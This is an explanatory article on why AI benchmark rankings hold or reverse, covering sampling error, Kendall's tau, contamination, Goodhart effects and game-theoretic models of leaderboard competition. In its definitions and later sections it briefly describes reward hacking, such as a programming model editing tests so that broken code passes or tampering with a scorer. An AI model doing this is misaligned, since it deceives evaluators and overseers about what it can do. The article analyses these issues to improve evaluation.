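# When AI benchmark rankings hold and when they reverse: distribution shift, benchmark-targeted training, reward hacking and saturation

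## Scores, rankings and what it takes to reverse an order

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to compare models, companies quote the results when they release a product, and public leaderboards rank models by score. Most current benchmarks test large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice exam questions to repairs of real software. Most comparisons are between finished models, though researchers also use benchmarks to compare training methods.

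People usually consult a benchmark to find out which model is better at mathematics, programming or reading, rather than how models do on its particular questions. Nobody can observe that ability, the *latent quality*, directly, so they use the score to estimate it. The scores can be too high or too low, and the *ranking*, the order of models from best to worst that the scores imply, can put the wrong model ahead. If every model scores twenty points too high, the scores overstate ability, but the ranking may still be perfect.

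### From answers to an order

The marking rule turns a model's answer to each task into a number, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is the average of these numbers, so a model that solves 410 of 500 tasks scores 82%. Sorting the models by score gives the ranking. The *score gap* is the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark. The ranking doesn't show the size of this gap, so leads of 0.2 points and 30 points can both appear as a difference of one place.

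A ranking depends on the scoring rule as well as the tasks, so a benchmark that scores the same answers in more than one way can yield several rankings. *HoloCosm* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings that 85 official metrics produced within 15 benchmark set-ups. Many pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and on several benchmarks some pairs tended to rank models in opposite orders. Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark, has four metrics, and only one of the six possible pairs produced closely matching rankings.

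If the makers of a benchmark replace its questions with harder ones and every model loses 15 points, the gaps between models and their order stay the same. Lin and colleagues rely on this fact in a method for shortening benchmarks. They estimate each model's full score from a small subset of items, then add the same correction to every estimate. This improves the estimated scores and cannot change the ranking.

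Real changes are never quite so even, but the order can survive them too. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded the questions of three benchmarks without changing their meaning, and scores shifted by a statistically significant amount on all three. But on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, changing the sentence structure barely affected the ranking, even though larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones. If the larger models were also the stronger ones, as is usual, the gaps narrowed but did not close.

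### The reversal condition

How uneven a change has to be before it reverses an order is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let model A lead model B by a gap *d*. A change to the test, the scoring or the training adds an error *x* to A's score and an error *y* to B's, where either may be negative. The new gap is

*d* + *x* − *y*,

and B overtakes A exactly when *y* − *x* > *d*, that is, when B's error exceeds A's by more than the original gap.

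If A scores 82 and B scores 78, *d* is 4. If both then lose 20 points, *y* − *x* is zero and A still leads by 4. If instead A loses 6 points and B loses 1, *y* − *x* is 5 and B leads, 77 to 76. The second change reverses the order even though A and B both lose far fewer points than in the first.

An evaluator often knows roughly how large the errors are but not their direction. In the worst case, A's error is downward and B's is upward, but the order still holds if the sizes of the two errors sum to less than *d*. If no model's score moves by more than 1.5 points, every lead above 3 points survives, and if all neighbours in the ranking are more than 3 points apart, the whole ranking survives. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since the pair whose scores both fell by 20 points kept its order.

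What happens to a ranking therefore depends on how unequally a change affects the models and how close their scores were beforehand. When scores are close, even small changes can reorder the models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 15 models under three versions of the prompt, the instructions that accompany each task. The typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between versions, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The strong and weak groups stayed separate, but in the middle, where scores were close, a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model several places.

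### Where the errors come from

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the test items used for a ranking and the items on which people later judge the models. A *structure-preserving change*, such as a paraphrase, leaves the task and the reasoning it needs the same. A *structure-altering change* adds a new requirement, such as exploring an unknown environment before acting. A paraphrase is more likely to produce an error shared across models than a task that requires an ability the models may have to very different degrees.

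*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's test items or answers in a model's training data. It can raise the score of a model trained on those items but not the score of a rival that wasn't, which biases the comparison between them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination. *SPENCE* (2026) does this for four benchmarks that require models to translate plain questions into database queries. On the three older benchmarks, accuracy fell as the researchers' paraphrases moved further from the original wording, while on BIRD, a newer one, there was little or no clear decline. Memorised wording would produce that difference, but the benchmarks differ in more than age, and the pattern is only indirect evidence of contamination.

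A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using its items. *Training on the test task* means using knowledge of the kind of task a benchmark contains when training a model, for example by adding many multiple-choice questions to the training data before a multiple-choice exam. Evaluators can even out such preparation with *train-before-test*, also called tune-before-test, in which they fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it.

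*Reward hacking* is earning a score by exploiting a flaw in the scorer or the environment instead of doing the intended task. For example, a programming model might edit the tests so that its broken code passes. As with contamination, only the models that do it benefit.

The *harness* is the software around a model in a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, handles memory and retries, and extracts the final answer from the model's text. Two laboratories can report different scores for the same model if they use different harnesses. When two models are tested in different harnesses, the difference between their scores reflects the harnesses as well as the models.

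*Saturation* affects the other side of the inequality, the gap *d*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are so close together that it cannot reliably separate them. The gap is then so small that almost any error is enough to reverse the order. Researchers have several measures of saturation.

The same analysis applies to latent quality if *d* is the true difference in ability and the errors are everything else in the score. A benchmark's signal is *weakened* when a higher score still indicates a better model but less reliably, *lost* when a higher score carries no information about which model is better, and *reversed* when a higher score indicates a worse model. A reversed signal is a much stronger claim than a reversed pair. Every imperfect benchmark puts some pairs in the wrong order, but its signal is reversed only if the higher scorer is the worse model more often than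 not.

### Kendall's tau

Researchers usually measure the agreement between two rankings of models with *Kendall's tau*, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938. Tau is the share of all model pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Two identical rankings have a tau of 1, a ranking and its reverse have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

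Suppose one test ranks five models A, B, C, D, E and a second ranks them B, A, D, C, E. Five models form ten pairs. The tests disagree about two of them, A and B and C and D, and agree about the other eight. Tau is the share of pairs they agree on minus the share they disagree on, so it is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. Two swaps between neighbours, which may look trivial to a casual reader, are enough to lower tau from 1 to 0.6.

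If latent quality were observable, tau between scores and quality would show whether the signal was weakened (between 0 and 1), lost (0) or reversed (negative). At a tau of 0.6, the higher scorer would be the better model in 80% of pairs.

With more models, the same tau allows far more reversed pairs. Among 34 models there are 561 pairs, and a tau of 0.9 leaves about 28 of them reversed. Those 28 could be swaps scattered among near-equals, or they could all come from one model dropping from first place to 29th while the others keep their relative order. If each of the 34 models instead swapped places with a neighbour, none would keep its rank, yet tau would be higher, at 0.94. Tau therefore doesn't show whether the first-place model has kept its position, which has to be checked directly.

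The composition of the panel matters as much as its size. The example of 34 models comes from *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), which tested them on paraphrased questions. Five of the models had systematically low accuracy. Of the 561 possible pairs, 145, or about a quarter, match one of those five with one of the other 29, and almost any reasonable test would order these pairs correctly. The effect grows when the models in a panel are more spread out in ability. If 34 models fall into four tiers of eight or nine, with the tiers far enough apart that no test confuses them, and the order within each tier is random on each test, the expected tau is still about 0.77, even though neither test can distinguish between models in the same tier.

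Verbal labels for tau therefore mean little without a description of the panel. *Benchmark^2* (2026) defines a stability score as the average tau between rankings from repeated random samples of a benchmark's items. It classes any score above 0.7 as high, which would include the coin-toss panel. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, by contrast, a tau of 0.87 for both SQuAD, a reading test, and AMEGA, a medical one, is below the threshold for even moderate equivalence, while MMLU reaches 0.99.

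Another common statistic is the share of cases in which the ranking changes at all. This is a strict standard because one swap between neighbours counts as a change, even though among six models it leaves tau at 0.87. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that a single alteration of the prompt changed the order of six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in 63% of cases. That figure shows that exact orders are fragile, but it doesn't measure how far models moved. The worst alterations, extra quotation marks and blank lines around the question, did reorder the six substantially.

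### The sampling error of a gap

A ranking contains error even when nothing changes, because a test includes only some of the questions its makers could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats those questions as a random draw from a large unseen pool. The *standard error* of a score is then the typical distance between the score on this draw and the score on the whole pool. When answers are marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions.

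If two models score 80% and 82% on 500 tasks, the size of the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, their standard errors are about 1.8 and 1.7 points. If an analyst treats the two runs as independent, the squares of these errors add up, and the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the higher-scoring model's true position could be anywhere from a 7-point lead to a 3-point deficit.

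That calculation wastes information, since both models attempted the same tasks. Both tend to fail unusually hard tasks, and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Only the tasks on which the models disagree provide evidence about which is better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the variance of the per-task difference as *q* + *r* − (*q* − *r*)², where *q* is the share of tasks that only the first model solves and *r* the share that only the second solves. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of the 500 tasks, with 30 solved only by the leader and 20 only by its rival. The variance is 0.06 + 0.04 − 0.02², and dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.4 points.

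The comparison is much more precise, but the lead is still unproven, because fifty tosses of a fair coin split 30 to 20 or more unevenly about one time in five.

Assuming that two models disagree on only 10% of tasks is also favourable. Across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and many benchmarks, Wang found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. At 80% accuracy on 500 tasks, this rule of thumb gives a standard error of 1.8 points, which corresponds to disagreement on about 16% of the tasks. Part of the error arises because a model may answer the same question differently on each attempt. Evaluators can reduce that part by averaging repeated attempts, but averaging does not remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark of only 164 problems, Wang estimates that a typical pair of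 models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

A gap between two models can be statistically significant on one test even if the benchmark is too small to detect gaps of that size reliably. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a benchmark needs the difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. In the 500-task example, this is 4 points under the favourable assumption and 5 under Wang's rule. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied the same standard to published results. It compared five models of similar size on four tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, which gave 40 comparisons. All seven gaps of 2 points or less failed the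 standard, as did four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps passed. Kotawala points out that a failure does not mean the two models are equal, only that the benchmark is too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

Adding questions to a benchmark does less to settle a ranking when the questions resemble each other. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, has 12,032 questions, yet Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten still could not be detected reliably. The count rose to six once he allowed for the grouping of questions into 14 subjects. One of the two added was a gap of 6.6 points between fourth and fifth place, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. That lead came largely from particular subjects, so a different mix of subjects could have changed it substantially. Miller measured the same effect on single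 scores. For DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error is three times as large when it accounts for the grouping as when it treats the questions as independent.

A leaderboard also makes many comparisons at once, and some will look significant by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. The test for each pair had a false-alarm rate of 5%, but at least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of runs. The paper also compared six real models that scored within 5.3 points of each other on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly when each was tested in isolation, and three did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

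Sampling error limits how high a tau to expect from a retest. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) repeatedly drew a random half of its benchmark's 899 questions and ranked the top ten models again. In a preliminary run, the average tau with the full ranking was 0.89, and the leader kept first place 94% of the time. The rankings differed this much even though the models were the same and every question in the half-tests was also in the full test. A tau of 0.89 between an old test of that size and a new one would therefore not, by itself, be evidence that the new questions favoured different models.

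## Theory: when distortions leave an order intact and when optimization reverses it

An error that all models share doesn't change their ranking. Theorists have used this fact to work out which comparisons are safe and how training models for a particular benchmark affects the ranking.

### Comparing methods and comparing models

Researchers use benchmarks both to compare training algorithms under controlled conditions and to find out what a finished model can do. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* (Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase, 2025) argues that people often confuse the two. Comparing methods requires only the correct order of scores, so a distortion that does not depend on the model does no harm. Assessing a finished model requires accurate scores, which contamination or a mismatch between the test and the real task can bias.

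Suppose a researcher trains a model with some method, and its score is roughly

*b* + *g* + *u*,

where *b* is the level of the model before training, *g* is the gain from the method and *u* is a distortion in the test. In a controlled comparison *b* and *u* are the same for every method, and the gap between two scores is the gap between the two gains. Outside the laboratory, *b* and *u* differ from one model to the next, and the gap contains all three differences.

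With simple formulas and synthetic experiments, Salaudeen and colleagues show that this confusion can reverse a ranking of methods. In a hypothetical example, method P adds 5 points to any model and method Q adds 2. One company applies P to a model that scores 60. Another applies Q to a model that scores 66, but 6 of those points come from test questions in its training data. The finished models score 65 and 68, so an observer who judges the methods by these scores will prefer Q. If both companies had started from the same model, P would have won by 3 points, even if that model was contaminated, because the contamination would have raised both scores equally.

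A leaderboard of released models has the weaknesses of both uses. Its readers care about the order, as in a comparison of methods, but nobody has controlled the conditions. In the lecture slides *What Benchmarks Really Measure*, Salaudeen says this makes current rankings hard to interpret, because observers know too little to draw conclusions about methods from them.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo points out that a team improving its own model can be guided by a rough order of scores, while someone deciding whether a system is fit for release needs the level of the scores to be accurate. Koyejo also lists a third property, the construct, which is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Each of the three can survive a change that destroys another, so a stable order does not show that the scores are accurate or that the test measures the right ability.

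Rankings from controlled comparisons seem to hold across tasks and datasets in at least one field. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) compared algorithms on randomly generated prediction tasks and on clinically meaningful ones, and found largely the same ranking on both. The ranking also largely carried over from one dataset to another, but the paper treats this result as preliminary because it used only two datasets.

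Even in a controlled comparison, the order can change, because a method can suit one kind of test better than another. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compared nine training configurations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that used different policies for the training data. One summary of the results covered six benchmarks, five in mathematics and none in logic, while another gave mathematics, logic and science equal weight. Different methods led the two summaries, and the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.33. One configuration had the highest average in logic, 59.0, and the lowest in science, 44.2, so leaving out logic affected some methods more than others.

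The negative correlation is weak evidence of a true reversal. With nine configurations, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 40% of the time. The spread between configurations on the mathematics-heavy summary was also only 0.90 points, so small errors could account for much of that order. The comparison does show that two reasonable summaries of the same controlled experiment can rank different configurations first.

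### Quality plus a bonus

The unequal part of the error can be called a *bonus*: whatever a model scores beyond its latent quality because of preparation for the benchmark, contamination or reward hacking. If *S* is the score, *Q* the quality and *B* the bonus, then

*S* = *Q* + *B*.

Covariance is a measure of whether two quantities tend to be high together (positive) or whether one tends to be high when the other is low (negative). The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

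cov(*S*, *Q*) = cov(*Q* + *B*, *Q*) = var(*Q*) + cov(*B*, *Q*).

A correlation always has the same sign as the covariance. Score and quality therefore correlate negatively only when

cov(*B*, *Q*) < −var(*Q*).

Dividing both sides by var(*Q*) shows what the condition requires: on the straight line that best predicts bonus from quality, bonus must fall by more than one point for each extra point of quality.

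This condition is hard to meet. If bonuses are unrelated to quality, the covariance of bonus and quality is zero. Variation in the bonuses then weakens the correlation between score and quality, but the correlation stays positive however much they vary. When bonus and quality vary equally, for example, it is 0.71. The correlation becomes negative only if weaker models have larger bonuses, by a wide enough margin to outweigh the differences in quality.

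The condition is easier to meet among the models at the top of a leaderboard. In the following example, developers have optimized models A, B and C for the benchmark, which adds 30 to each model's score. They have not optimized the other four models for it.

| Model | Quality | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 30 | 82 |
| B | 48 | 30 | 78 |
| C | 44 | 30 | 74 |
| D | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 0 | 60 |
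| F | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| G | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The seven models form 21 pairs. The scores put 13 in the right order and 8 in the wrong one, so Kendall's tau between score and quality is 5/21, or 0.24, a weak positive correlation. Among the five top scorers, only 4 of the 10 pairs are in the right order, so tau is −0.2 and higher scores tend to go with lower quality.

The covariances change in the same way. Over all seven models, the variance of quality is 88 and the covariance of bonus and quality is −51, which is not negative enough to outweigh the variance. Among the top five, the variance is 86 and the covariance is −122, which is. Cutting the list at fifth place removes F and G, two models of modest quality whose low scores were accurate. A model can reach the top five through high quality or a large bonus, so the remaining models tend to have one or the other. A buyer who picks the top scorer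 gets model A, whose quality of 52 equals the average of the seven, so picking a model at random would do as well on average.

The ranking depends on the size of the bonus as well as its direction. The best model, D, leads A by 18 points of quality, so A overtakes D only if A's bonus exceeds 18. If A's bonus were 10 instead of 30, D would stay first, and tau would be 0.71 over all seven models and 0.8 among the top five.

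The scores also order A, B and C correctly among themselves, and likewise D, E, F and G. They mislead only in comparisons between an optimized model and one that was not optimized. Schmon (2026) argues more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the benchmark for the system in question. The same benchmark can therefore support different conclusions about systems with different optimization histories. Schmon also treats saturation as evidence about whether scores still support claims about the ability, not just as a sign that the field needs harder tests. The paper proposes that benchmark papers include a short "Validity Transfer Report" stating their assumptions.

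A reader who knew how each of the seven models was trained could avoid mistakes by comparing optimized models only with each other, and likewise for the models that were not optimized. In practice, developers disclose little about training, and models do not divide neatly into these two groups. A report of assumptions may therefore help a reader identify which comparisons to distrust, but not how large the bonus is.

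### Extreme scores and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four effects that often go by this name. The effects differ in what they do to a ranking.

The *regressional* effect arises because picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, so the winner is usually not as good as its score. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, are unrelated and vary equally, 10 extra points of score predict only 5 extra points of quality. The top scorer still has the highest expected quality, so the error weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it.

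In the *extremal* effect, a relationship that holds among ordinary scores breaks down among very high ones. The *causal* effect arises when score and quality are correlated, but the things that raise the score don't produce the quality. For example, better models may be better at putting their answers in the required format, but training a weak model on the format raises its score without improving its reasoning. The *adversarial* effect involves people with goals of their own, such as a developer who looks for the easiest way to get a high rank. Once developers choose their bonuses this way, we no longer have any reason to expect bonus and quality to be unrelated.

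Even bonuses unrelated to quality can produce a reversal at the extremes if their distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In a simple example, scores have no maximum, and quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Most models (99%) have no bonus. The other 1% have a bonus equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 500, a crude stand-in for a heavy tail.

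Models that score 70 then have an average quality of 69.9, and those that score 80 an average of 78.7. At a score of 90 the average quality falls to 65.9, and at 100 to 50.4, barely above the average for all models. A quality of 90 is four standard deviations above the average, and so few models are that good that most of those scoring 90 are mediocre models with a large bonus. Expected quality therefore rises with the score up to about 83, falls until about 100 and then stays level. Between 83 and 100 a higher score indicates a worse model on average, and above 100 the score no longer helps to predict quality. The correlation between score and quality across all models is still positive, at 0.33, so it would not reveal this pattern.

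*On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of heavily optimizing a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

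Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the training reward imperfectly estimates a program's usefulness. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the program close to its starting version. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some programs can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty while being no more useful than the starting version. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to usefulness, relaxing the penalty makes the program more useful. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so the worst case is possible but doesn't seem to describe those models. In other experiments with reward models, however, measured usefulness rose and then fell.

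These results apply only loosely to most leaderboards. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a bonus measured in percentage points cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The seven-model example shows that a ranking based on a bounded score can still reverse at the top, but there the reversal happens because weaker models get larger bonuses. Predicting whether that will happen on a real benchmark requires knowing who would choose to spend resources on a bonus.

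### Leaderboards as a game between developers

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) treats that choice as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the others respond. The benchmark designer first fixes the testing procedure. The developers then simultaneously decide how much effort to put into training for that benchmark. They know the quality of one another's models, but the designer does not.

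Each developer receives a reward that depends only on its rank, such as publicity or customers, and pays for its effort. Its payoff is

*R*(rank) − *c*(*e*),

where *R* is the reward and *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort *e*. Chen and colleagues assume that effort gets no cheaper as a developer does more of it, and that its total cost eventually exceeds any reward.

They also assume that a better model always scores higher at the same level of effort, and that effort never lowers a score but has diminishing returns as the score approaches a ceiling. Finally, they assume that a weaker model needs extra effort to match a stronger one, and that this extra effort does not shrink as the target score rises. For example, if a small model needs 500 more training steps than a large one to reach 80%, it must need at least 500 more than the large one to reach 85%.

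The game has a *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium* if the developers can settle on levels of effort at which none of them would gain by changing only its own. Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking follows the models' quality at any such equilibrium. Suppose a weaker model outscored a stronger one at equilibrium. The weaker model's developer must find the lead worth the extra effort it takes beyond matching the stronger model's score. The stronger model's developer could reach the higher score with no more additional effort than that, and it would start from a lower level of effort, where adding more is less of a burden. It has at least as much to gain, so it would increase its effort, which contradicts the assumption that the developers were at equilibrium.

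The same reasoning shows that no developer spends anything at equilibrium. The weakest model will finish last whatever its developer spends, so its developer spends nothing. The next-weakest model then beats it without any spending, so its developer spends nothing either, and so on up to first place. This step requires that ties go to the better model.

Whether the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium then depends on whether zero effort is stable. Starting from zero, the way to gain with the least effort is to overtake the model one place above. Zero effort is therefore stable only if, for every pair of neighbours, the effort of overtaking at least offsets the extra reward for the higher place.

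A contest between two developers shows why. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second and, when neither developer is making any effort, the weaker one can take the lead with effort worth 3, for a net gain of 7. The stronger developer retakes the lead with a small effort, and both keep raising their effort until the weaker one would need more than 10 to lead, so it stops trying. The stronger developer then has no reason to continue its effort, but if it stops too, the weaker one can again take first place with an effort of 3.

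The difference in reward between adjacent ranks therefore matters more than the total reward. If only first place is rewarded, the pressure to overtake is concentrated at the top. If the top ten all receive the same reward, it is concentrated around tenth place. When rewards decline gradually, each developer has less to gain from overtaking the one above. Overtaking is also easier when scores are close together, as they are on saturated benchmarks and on tests so hard that every model does badly.

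Chen and colleagues conclude that the main danger is an endless contest rather than a stable but wrong ranking. The leaderboard can still mislead readers, because it shows one moment in that contest, and at some moments the weaker model is ahead. The proof also covers only strategies in which each developer settles on a single level of effort, so it does not rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random and a weaker model sometimes wins.

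### How common training removes the incentive

The designer can change the game through train-before-test. In the theoretical model, this common training starts every developer at the same level of effort. Returns diminish from there, so the developer of a weaker model needs more additional training to close the gap. Chen and colleagues prove that the effort needed to overtake never falls as common training increases. Once there is enough common training to make overtaking unprofitable for every pair of neighbours, there is an equilibrium in which no developer adds effort and the models rank by quality, and further common training preserves it.

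To see how much training this might take, they used Winogrande, a test in which a model must work out what a pronoun refers to. They fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples each. They treated size as a proxy for latent quality. They then fitted a curve to each model's accuracy. The curve assumes that accuracy, once transformed to account for its floor and ceiling, rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

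Without common training, 18 additional steps are enough to change the ranking of at least one model. After 3,000 common steps, it takes 384,668 additional steps. After 500 common steps, the 14-billion-parameter model reaches 91.0%, and by the fitted curve the 7-billion-parameter model would need 5,890 more steps to match it.

Chen and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 384,668 steps from the curves, about 128 times beyond the longest training run they observed. On a logarithmic curve, such a number is very sensitive to small errors. If the logarithm of the total number of steps is 10% too high, the true figure is about 104,000. That would still be a very large increase from 18, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size, but both depend on the curves keeping the same shape far beyond the data.

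Chen and colleagues also estimate how little common training might be enough. For the pair of neighbours hardest to stabilize, they assume that the higher place is worth the cost of 1,000 training steps. About 4 common steps would then deter the weaker developer. By the same formula, a reward 1,000 times as large would require only about 40 steps, because the stronger model of the pair learns roughly three times as fast on the transformed scale. If the two learned at nearly the same rate, the required amount would grow almost in proportion to the reward. The estimate of 4 steps therefore depends heavily on a favourable gap in learning rates and on the illustrative value they chose for the higher place.

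### How realistic the game is

Diminishing returns is the best-supported assumption. The five Winogrande curves flatten as training continues, and larger models stay ahead at every level of effort. The curves also fit the assumption that catching up gets no easier at higher scores, since the gap in effort between the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models is larger at 88% accuracy than at 86%. But all five models come from one family, and Chen and colleagues treat their earlier preparation as roughly equal, whereas leaderboards are hard to interpret because the models on them differ in earlier preparation.

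A weaker model may learn a particular task faster than a stronger one from another family, perhaps because its earlier training suited that task. Giving both models the same training could then put the weaker one ahead. The game rules this out by assuming that a better model always scores higher at the same effort, which means the ceilings are in order of quality too. The theorem therefore shows that train-before-test recovers the order by quality if performance after equal training reflects quality. Experiments with many model families provide better evidence than the proof on whether it does.

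Contamination and reward hacking fit the game's assumptions much less well than training on the test task does. A weak model can reach 100% by memorizing the answers or tampering with the scorer, so the highest score a model can reach no longer depends on its quality. Giving every model some practice on the task does not remove these advantages.

It also treats quality as a single number. Chen and colleagues allow for several abilities by giving each benchmark its own set of weights, but the "correct" order then depends on the weights. A benchmark that weights mathematics heavily may produce a stable order that is wrong for someone who needs a model that is good at logic, as the disagreement in *DataFlex-RL* suggests.

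The main analysis gives all developers the same costs, but an extension lets effort cost less for some, which has the same effect as giving them larger rewards. A level of common training that deters a university group may then fail to deter a large company. The game also assumes that scores are free of noise or, equivalently, that they are expected scores, whereas real leaderboards rank models by the scores they happened to get. When the gap between two models is smaller than the sampling error, the developer of the lower-ranked one may be able to overtake by entering several similar models and keeping the highest score, without any benchmark-specific training.

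Finally, the designer must be able to fine-tune every model, which is impossible when a company offers a model only through an online service that doesn't allow fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure takes computing time and can make it harder to distinguish what a model can already do from how well it adapts. A buyer who will use a model without fine-tuning it may care more about its performance before the common training.

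### When the evaluator knows less than the developer

Even a perfect contest on one benchmark measures only the abilities that the benchmark tests. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and faces a developer who may know others. Each task is weighted by its social importance, and the evaluator wants high weighted average performance across all tasks, including those missing from the test.

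If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer's best response is to train for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed set, there are circumstances in which this produces a model that is worse for society than another the developer could have built. This holds even if no test questions leak, because the developer only needs to know the kinds of task in the set.

Their proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep its tasks secret and draw from them at random. The developer then maximizes its expected score over all the tasks it thinks might appear, including some the evaluator has never thought of. In the simplest version, with a single randomly drawn task, the loss to society is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the true social weights. Here *B* is the largest possible difference between two models on any task (not the bonus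 in the earlier equations), and the distance is the share of weight the developer places on the wrong tasks. The loss is an average of differences on single tasks, so it can never exceed *B*, and the bound is informative only when the developer misplaces less than a quarter of the weight.

The study has one developer and therefore no ranking, but it suggests why models with large bonuses might be worse ones. In their experiment, Truong and colleagues give the developer a fixed capacity to divide among skills, with the squares of the skill levels summing to no more than 1. Suppose two skills, mathematics and translation, are equally important, but the benchmark tests only mathematics and scores are proportional to skill. A balanced model has 0.71 of each skill, so its score and its average skill are both 0.71. A model with all of its capacity in mathematics scores 1 but has an average skill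 of only 0.5. Between these two extremes, shifting capacity toward mathematics raises the score and lowers average skill, so the benchmark ranks equally well-resourced developers who specialize to different degrees in exactly the reverse order of their models' average skill.

Differences in resources make a reversal less likely. A developer with twice the capacity that puts all of it into mathematics would score 2 and have an average skill of 1, beating the small balanced model on both measures. Whether a real ranking reverses therefore depends on how much developers differ in specialization relative to total capacity. Assuming a fixed budget also overstates the tradeoff between skills in many real cases, since training on mathematics may improve other skills.

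Scores from a few random tasks are noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise but lets the developer learn more about what the evaluator tests. Over repeated rounds, the developer learns which tasks to expect and begins to specialize. Truong and colleagues bound the resulting loss by 4*Bm*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of task observations so far and *N* is the number of tasks in existence. With 400 tasks and 32 observations per round, the bound exceeds *B* from the fifth round on and so guarantees nothing.

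The evaluator can recover by finding and filling gaps in its tests, for example after users report failures that the benchmark did not predict. Truong and colleagues simulated this with a pool of 400 tasks based on the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro. They used statistical analysis to reduce performance to eight underlying skills, and the simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that relied on four of them. Over 200 rounds, the developer's training drifted further and further from society's interests unless the evaluator filled gaps, in which case the drift peaked and then declined, faster when the gaps were filled more quickly. The worst combination was publishing many tasks and updating them slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

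The theorems depend on developers' beliefs, which outsiders cannot easily measure, so it is uncertain how much a real evaluator would gain from secrecy. Private tests are also harder for the public to audit. Rapid correction may be the hardest part in practice. HELM, a widely used collection of language-model benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

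## Retests of classifiers on new and shifted data

The most direct way to find out whether a ranking holds on a different test is to build a second test and score the same models on it. The best-known early retests used image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers had already published code for many classifiers with widely different accuracies.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

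CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as dogs and trucks. The most widely used version of ImageNet, another picture collection, has 1,000 categories. By 2018 researchers had compared models on the same test pictures for almost ten years, often adjusting a model's settings until its test score improved. This can cause *adaptive overfitting*, in which models become better suited to the test items than to other items of the same kind. It can happen even if no model trains on the test items, because developers use the scores to decide what to change.

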